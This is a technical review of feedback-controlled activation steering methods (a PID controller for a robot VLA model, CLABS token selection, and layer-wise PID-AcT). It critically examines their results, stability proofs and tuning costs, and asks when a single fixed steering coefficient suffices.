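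The robot study's PID controller uses K_p = 4, K_i = 0.5 and K_d = 1. Its output can range from 0 to 20 and replaces the values of ten motion-related neurons. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a second controller, a network that learns by trial and error to choose a separate value for each neuron. That controller starts from the PID controller's outputs, and its reward depends on completing tasks as well as on steering.

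The main tests used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on simulated household tasks. The table gives averages over four sets of ten tasks, with 20 attempts at each task. The goal was to make the robot arm move faster, and the PID controller's setpoint was 30 cm per second.

| Steering for speed | Average speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Fixed value of 5 | 14.4 | 71.6% |
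| Fixed value of 10 | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Fixed value of 20 | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| PID | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 76.1% |

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* presents this as a better balance between steering and success than fixed values allow. The balance is better than with a fixed value of 20, but the PID controller barely changed the arm's speed, and a fixed value of 5 gave about the same speed and task success. On the paper's preferred measure, which counts only fast movement, the PID controller and the unsteered model also have the same average, 3.0. Steering for height gave a similar result, with task success of 71.0% for PID, 70.8% for a fixed value of 5 and 71.4% without steering.

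The robot's speed ended up nearly 16 cm per second below the controller's setpoint, although the integral term should have kept increasing the controller's output. If the controller measured speed in centimetres per second, the proportional term alone would have produced a value of about 64 and held the neurons at the limit of 20, where the robot almost always failed. Since the robot didn't fail, the controller presumably used other units or had some further restriction. Its actual outputs would help explain why it had so little effect.

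A smaller set of simulated tasks, based on the BridgeData V2 dataset, gives better evidence. There the PID controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm per second, and the success rate rose from 40% to 45.8%. The learned controller reached 21.4 cm per second and 48.9%. A fixed strength of 20 reached 25.2 cm per second but cut success to 14.9%. The comparison didn't include a lower fixed strength, and the other tests suggest that 20 was far too high.

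### CLABS: choosing which tokens to steer

Eshraghi and colleagues keep the strength fixed and control how often the model adds the steering vector. A budget sets the share of tokens to steer, such as 50%. An earlier paper from the same group, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), chose the tokens at random and found that steering a fraction of them kept most of the effect and harmed fluency less. CLABS is meant to improve on this random selection.

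At each token, the controller measures how far the activation extends in the wanted direction along the steering vector. It converts this into a score s(t), in standard deviations above or below the average on a calibration set. It then computes

- the error, e(t) = s* − s(t), where s* is the setpoint
- a leaky integral, ē(t) = (1 − β) ē(t−1) + β e(t)
- the probability of steering this token, p(t) = p₀ + K_p e(t) + K_i ē(t), kept between 0 and 1

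The controller then steers with probability p(t). Eshraghi and colleagues set s* to 0.75, K_p to 1, and both K_i and β to 0.2. They adjust the constant p₀ until the controller uses the intended budget.

Unlike an ordinary integral, the leaky version multiplies its old value by 0.8 at each token, so it mostly reflects errors from the last five or so tokens. Old errors soon fade, which prevents windup. However, the leaky integral cannot remove a residual error, because the weighted average of a constant error is just that constant.

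In the long run, a leaky integral therefore has the same effect as a higher proportional gain. In the heated room with K_p at 300, the proportional controller settled at 15 °C. Adding a leaky integral with a gain of 100 would bring the room to 16 °C, the same as raising K_p to 400. A true integral with that gain reached 20 °C.

The two kinds of control differ in the short run. With these gains, a constant error of e raises the steering probability by 1.2e, while an error of the same size that changes sign at every token moves it by only about 1.02e. So CLABS responds somewhat more to a lasting drift than to a brief dip.

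### What the stability theorem covers

Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the loop is stable under a simple model of how steering affects the score:

s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) b + g m(t) + noise

Here φ is how much of the score carries over to the next token, b is the level the score settles at without steering, and g is how much steering one token raises the next score. The value m(t) is 1 if the controller steers the token and 0 if it doesn't. The loop is stable if

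- 0 ≤ φ − gK_p < 1
- 0 ≤ gK_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gK_p)/β

The first condition stops the proportional term from correcting so strongly that it reverses the error. The second limits the integral gain. With β at 0.2, its right-hand side is at least 9, so a K_i of 0.2 easily satisfies it. These conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary.

When they hold, the average error settles at

e = [(1 − φ)(s* − b) − g p₀] / [1 − φ + g(K_p + K_i)]

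K_p and K_i appear only as a sum, so the leaky integral acts like extra proportional gain. Suppose φ is 0.5, g is 0.4, b is 0 and p₀ is 0.2. With K_p at 1 and no integral term, the score settles 0.33 standard deviations below the setpoint. Adding the leaky integral with K_i at 0.2 reduces this to 0.30. Stability limits K_i, so no allowed value can bring the error to zero unless p₀ is already right.

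The proof assumes that p(t) stays strictly between 0 and 1, which is unlikely at the gains used in the experiments. With K_p at 1, a change of one standard deviation in the score is enough to move the probability from 0 to 1. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability will be exactly 0 or 1 for more than 60% of tokens, and CLABS will work like a simple threshold for those tokens.

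The relationship between steering and the score is also less smooth than the model assumes. Because CLABS reads the activation before steering it, the next score changes only when steering has changed the chosen token. So g is effectively zero for many tokens and may be large for a few. Eshraghi and colleagues give no estimates of φ or g for the models they tested, so we can't check whether their gains meet the first condition.

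Even if the model were exact, it wouldn't explain why CLABS should beat random steering, because the model's average score depends only on the share of tokens steered. With the numbers above, steering half the tokens raises the average by 0.4, whichever tokens the controller chooses. Eshraghi and colleagues accept this and argue that the choice of tokens matters because steering affects some tokens more than others.

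### Results at matched budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on reducing toxicity, adding fear and adding sadness. Classifiers scored the text. Every method used the same steering vector and strength, and the share of steered tokens stayed within 4 percentage points of the budget.

The comparison included random choice, two methods that steer when the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, and a simpler method from the same paper called Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP). CFP steers a token whenever its score is below a threshold, with no memory of earlier tokens.

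CLABS and CFP changed the text most on both models and all three goals. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of random choice or the uncertainty methods. The differences narrowed as the budget grew. For the two emotions, steering about half the tokens with CLABS had 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token.

Eshraghi and colleagues looked for side effects by applying the toxicity vector while the models answered 200 ordinary instructions. A language model, GPT-5 mini, compared each answer with the unsteered one. The table gives the results for a budget of half the tokens.

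| Tokens steered | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: steered answer preferred | Llama: perplexity | Llama: steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | 21.4 | – |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 27.8 | 50.6% |
| Half, by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 22.8 | 57.0% |
| Half, by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 22.3 | 56.3% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 36.9 | 43.1% |

Part of this advantage could come from steering less often. The published check on steering budgets covers the toxicity and emotion tests, not these instructions. If the controllers kept settings calibrated on toxic prompts, they would steer fewer tokens in ordinary text, because that text already scores well, while random choice would still steer half of them. That would benefit users, but it wouldn't show that CLABS chooses tokens better than random choice does with the same budget.

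CLABS has lower perplexity than CFP in all 12 combinations of model, goal and budget that Eshraghi and colleagues tested with instructions. But CFP's answers won more often in 20 of 24 comparisons across two judges, though mostly by small margins. CFP has no integral term, so by this measure memory adds little to the quality of the answers.

An experiment in the paper's appendix tests the terms directly, on toxicity reduction with Gemma 2 2B at a budget of half the tokens:

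| What sets the probability | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 9.8 ± 0.7 |
| Leaky integral only | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 9.0 ± 0.5 |
| Proportional term only | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 8.9 ± 0.4 |
| Both terms | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 8.6 ± 0.2 |

The proportional term provides three quarters of the improvement over a constant probability. Adding the leaky integral raises the reduction from 0.21 to 0.24. With three runs of each version, that difference is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that reading the current activation helps than that remembering earlier ones does.

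All these tests use the same strength for every budget, including the test that steers every token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, so a strength that suits steering half the tokens is probably too high for steering all of them. Perplexity nearly doubled when every token was steered in Gemma, which also suggests that the strength was too high. Steering every token at a lower strength might give a similar effect with less damage, and would need no controller. Eshraghi and colleagues don't compare CLABS with that option.

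## What does tuning the gains cost, and when is one hand-tuned coefficient enough?

Tuning three gains on a grid can take 25 times as many trials as tuning one coefficient. Almost all of the extra compute goes into this tuning, because the controller adds very little during generation. Published sweeps and theory can narrow the search, but some search is still needed.

### Counting the choices

A grid search tries every combination of the chosen values, so each extra setting multiplies the number of trials.

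| Method | Settings | Trials at five values each |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | Strength | 5 |
| Layer-wise PI | K_p, K_i | 25 |
| Layer-wise PID | K_p, K_i, K_d | 125 |
| Token-wise PID for music | Three gains, setpoint, cap on the integral, cap on the strength, ramp length | 78,125 |

All four methods also require choosing a layer and supplying a set of examples. The music controller has an eighth setting, the number of features it tracks. Prokopiou and colleagues kept the search manageable by varying only one or two of the token-wise settings at a time.

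With sequential estimation, every new set of gains requires new vectors. Computing them takes less compute than evaluating them, since it needs one pass over the source examples and the target activations never change. Evaluation runs the model once for every token it generates. In the toxicity test, a single run generated 1,000 continuations and measured perplexity on 20,000 sentences. A grid of 125 settings would need 125,000 continuations and 2.5 million sentence measurements, before any repeats.

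For layer-wise control of music, Prokopiou and colleagues tried five values of K_p from 0.5 to 1.5, six of K_i from 0 to 0.2 and five of K_d from 0 to 0.1. With 25 pieces for each of the 150 combinations, they used 3,750 pieces for pitch and another 3,750 for note length.

A controller doesn't always remove the need to choose the original coefficient either. CLABS decides which tokens to steer, but someone still has to set the steering strength. Eshraghi and colleagues picked the largest strength that kept the text fluent on a calibration set. For toxicity, fear and sadness, this gave −35, 30 and 30 on Gemma 2 2B, and −4, 3 and 2.5 on Llama 3.1 8B.

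They also had to readjust the constant p₀ for every combination of gains, so that each combination steered the same share of tokens. They did this by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, and kept steering on during calibration because steering changes the controller's later readings. Narrowing p₀ to 1% of its starting range takes seven runs, so a grid of five values for K_p and five for K_i would need 175 calibration runs before evaluation.

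### The cost at generation

Prokopiou and colleagues timed their music model on 20 samples:

| | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| No steering | 9.11 ± 0.02 |
| Fixed steering through the sparse autoencoder | 9.50 ± 0.67 |
| Token-wise PID | 9.68 ± 0.60 |

The controller takes 1.9% longer than fixed steering, a difference of 0.18 milliseconds per token, which would add 90 milliseconds over 500 tokens. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference is about 0.9 standard errors, so it could be timing noise.

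CLABS should need even less compute. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that it adds about a millionth to the model's arithmetic for each token. Layer-wise PID needs no more arithmetic per token than mean-difference steering, because both add one stored vector per layer.

### What the gain sweeps found

Nguyen and colleagues varied all three gains in two experiments, jailbreaking Gemma-2-9B-it and reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. For jailbreaking, the biggest improvements came with K_i between 0.05 and 0.10. The paper describes these as reductions in harmfulness, although a jailbreak is meant to increase it. In Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off.

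Large values of K_i made results worse when K_p was small. Setting K_d between 0.01 and 0.05 reversed much of this decline, and on Gemma-2-2B it helped most when K_p was zero.

The one-number model from the discussion of overshoot predicts this pattern. For a positive magnification A, a controller without a derivative term is stable only if

K_i < K_p − 1 + 1/A

Lowering K_p by 0.1 therefore lowers the largest stable K_i by 0.1. The derivative term's benefit also fits the earlier result that it speeds up settling only when K_i is above half this limit.

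The sweeps are almost the missing comparison between PID and a tuned fixed strength, because they also vary K_p. But the published results include only toxicity and jailbreaking scores. Perplexity may have kept rising after toxicity levelled off, in which case the best K_i would be lower than it appears from these scores.

The results also suggest a much smaller search, which could fix K_p at 1, leave out the derivative term and try five values of K_i. This takes as many trials as tuning one coefficient. The music experiments give this some support. For pitch, PI and PID control both scored around 500 on Fréchet Music Distance and were within 3 points of each other at all four strengths. However, the derivative term seemed to help with steering towards lower pitch, where degradation was 5.5 with PI and 3.6 with PID.

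### Do good gains carry over?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the pattern holds across architectures and "generalizes without retraining". Their two sweeps cover different tasks and model sizes, but both models belong to the Gemma 2 family.

Gains tuned on one model may partly carry over to another because they multiply the mean difference, so the steering strength adjusts automatically to the scale of each model's activations. CLABS instead uses a vector of length 1, which may explain why its strengths differ about tenfold between Gemma and Llama. But a fixed coefficient on a raw mean difference has the same advantage as the PID gains, and Rodríguez and colleagues found that a strength of 1 worked best for Mean-AcT on both of their language models.

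The layer-wise music experiments point the other way. These were the best gains in the search by Prokopiou and colleagues:

| | K_p | K_i | K_d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Note length | 1.25 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

Steering pitch required eight times the K_i that steering note length did in the same model, and both values fall outside the 0.05 to 0.10 range that worked for Gemma. The paper attributes the eightfold difference to the model resisting changes in pitch more strongly than changes in note length.

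The factor of eight is uncertain, though. 0.025 and 0.2 are the smallest and largest nonzero K_i in the grid, so the best values could lie further apart. The best K_p for pitch is also the largest one tried.

The ranking is noisy too. The winning pitch setting had a degradation score of 7.91 in the search but 5.0 in a later test at the same strength, presumably with the same gains. The search score is defined as the change in the attribute divided by 1 plus the degradation. For pitch it was 32.86, which at a degradation of 7.91 would require a shift of 293 semitones. MIDI covers only 127, so at least one of these figures must measure something else.

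For token-wise control, Prokopiou and colleagues used a K_i of 0.05 for pitch and 0.025 for note length. Their robustness tests happen to include both values for both attributes, at 20 pieces each:

| | K_i = 0.025 | K_i = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch (semitones) | 73.6 | 73.0 |
| Degradation when steering pitch | 3.75 | 3.54 |
| Average note length (ticks) | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Degradation when steering note length | 8.72 | 7.18 |

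Swapping the gains makes little difference, so the twofold ratio doesn't show that the two attributes need different settings.

Halving or doubling K_p or K_i left the average pitch between 72.8 and 75.1 semitones. Degradation ranged from 0.61 to 4.24, but it varied almost as much between batches with identical settings.

The controller reached nearly the same pitch as the fixed strength with far less steering, so pitch seems to depend little on strength over this range. This also supports using a fixed coefficient, because when pitch depends so little on strength, almost any sensible coefficient or set of gains will work.

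The ramp length mattered more than the gains. Raising the setpoint over 16 steps gave a pitch of 70.1 and a degradation of 10.17, while raising it over 32 steps gave a pitch of 73.9 and a degradation of 0.82. At 256 steps, the pitch fell to 71.2.

### Can theory replace the search?

Nguyen and colleagues derive their gains one at a time. The proportional loop converges fastest when K_p is 1. With K_p at 1, they recommend a K_i of 1/(4M), where M is the most that any layer can magnify an error. They then add a K_d small enough to keep the loop stable.

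This recipe has some success on Gemma-2-9B-it. With M set to 4.35, the highest value that fits the paper's stability range for that model, the recipe gives a K_i of 0.057, which is within the range that worked best in the sweep. The theory would have saved many trials here, though this is only one model.

Using the recipe on another model requires measuring M. This means finding each layer's average Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input affect its output, and then the most that matrix can stretch a vector. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, each layer's matrix has 16.8 million entries. An engineer can estimate the largest stretch without writing out the matrix, but this still takes repeated calculations on the model.

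The limit on K_d depends on how smoothly the error falls, which must also be measured. Nguyen and colleagues suggest estimating this smoothness from a run of the PI controller and adding a safety margin, so even setting K_d from the theory requires a trial run.

The linear model is also least reliable when steering is strong. The paper's appendix includes the nonlinear effects that the model leaves out in the disturbance, and these effects grow with the square of the distance between a steered activation and its target.

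The proof of the PI stability condition also contains a sign mistake. It bounds the error and its running sum with a two-by-two matrix, but the characteristic equation has q + MK_i where it should have q − MK_i. With the correct sign, the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 for every positive K_i, so the bound grows from layer to layer and doesn't prove stability. The condition does hold in the one-number model if A is positive and the same at every layer, which may be why the recipe still gives sensible values.

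Even in that model, the recipe can be far from the best choice. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that working on one gain at a time "may miss optimal choices" and can overlook other workable regions. They suggest numerical optimisation as future work. An example with M at 4.35 shows how much this can matter:

| Gains | Layers needed to halve the error where A = 1 | Largest first swing, as a share of the initial error |
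|---|---|---|
| K_p = 1, K_i = 0.057 (one at a time) | 11 | 25% |
| K_p = 1.23, K_i = 0.23 (chosen together) | 2.7 | 100% |

The recipe sets K_i for the direction that the layers magnify most, so the error shrinks slowly in directions they magnify less. Choosing the gains together speeds this up fourfold but causes a much larger overshoot. The faster setting is far outside the paper's stability condition, yet it is stable in the one-number model. Neither setting is better for every purpose, and theory can't determine how much overshoot a user should accept.

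Checking the gains of CLABS against its stability condition requires estimates of φ, the share of the score that carries over to the next token, and g, the effect of steering one token on the next score. One could estimate both by steering tokens at random and fitting a linear model that predicts the next score from the current score and whether the token was steered. With K_p at 1, the condition would require g to be no larger than φ.

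Passing this check wouldn't identify the best gains. Eshraghi and colleagues point out that their formula for the residual error assumes a fixed p₀, but they recalibrate p₀ for each set of gains in their experiments. They therefore can't use the formula to predict which controller will perform best at a given budget, and rely on experiments instead.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would compare a fixed coefficient with sequential P, PI and PID control, using the same examples and layers for all four. Each method would get the same number of trials, say 50. The fixed method could spend them on different strengths, and PID on random combinations of gains. (Random combinations try 50 different values of each gain, while a grid of 64 tries only four.)

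The researchers would compute the vectors on one set of prompts, choose the settings on a second and report results on a third. The third set matters because the more settings they try, the more likely the best score is to look good by chance. Suppose every setting has a true toxicity rate of 0.68%, the rate sequential Mean-AcT had on Gemma, and each is tested on a separate batch of 1,000 continuations. On average, the best of 5 settings will appear to have a rate of 0.39%, and the best of 125 a rate of 0.12%. Both drops from 0.68% are larger than PID's reported advantage of 0.17 points.

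The results should be curves of effect against quality, drawn by varying each method's overall strength. They should cover a wide range of strengths, because raising the strength doesn't always increase the effect. In the layer-wise music tests, raising it from 1 to 2 lowered the average pitch from about 82 to 79 semitones under all three controllers.

The published tests meet parts of this standard:

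| Requirement | Nguyen and colleagues | Prokopiou and colleagues, layer-wise | Eshraghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of trials | No | No; 5 of 150 settings used K_p alone | Equal calibration of budgets, but not of gains |
| Separate data for choosing and testing | For the jailbreaking vectors; none described for the gains | New pieces in later tests | Yes |
| Effect and quality over a range | For images, at equal strengths | Yes, with small samples | Over a range of budgets, at one strength |
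| Each term tested separately | Yes, but without quality scores | Yes | Yes, at one budget on one model |

Eshraghi and colleagues handle data most carefully, using 200 examples of each kind to build a vector, 100 others for calibration and 300 more for evaluation.

### When one coefficient is enough

If someone steers only one layer, layer-wise feedback can't work, so it makes sense to tune a single strength. It also makes sense for behaviours that change little over a wide range of strengths, as pitch did in the music model.

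Whether tuning the gains is worthwhile also depends on how many outputs a user can score. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference as large as the one between sequential Mean-AcT and PID-AcT on Gemma, a user needs about 32,000 continuations per method. The larger gap on Llama takes about 6,200. A team that reviews a few hundred answers by hand can't tell whether the extra gains helped, and would do better to use those reviews to choose one strength well.

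For a system that produces text on a large scale, 125 trials could easily be justified, because PID would prevent about 4,900 toxic continuations in every million if the Llama result holds up. A search is also worthwhile when a fixed strength damages the text before it changes the behaviour enough. If prompts need very different strengths, that is a reason to consider a token-wise controller rather than stored PID vectors.

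Someone who already steers several layers can check whether the extra gains are worth tuning without running a full search. They can first switch to sequential estimation, which still has only one coefficient and gave more than half of PID's improvement in the toxicity tests. They can then try K_i at 0.05 and 0.10, with K_p at 1 and no derivative term. If neither of these two extra trials improves the behaviour at equal text quality, a full search of the gains is hard to justify.
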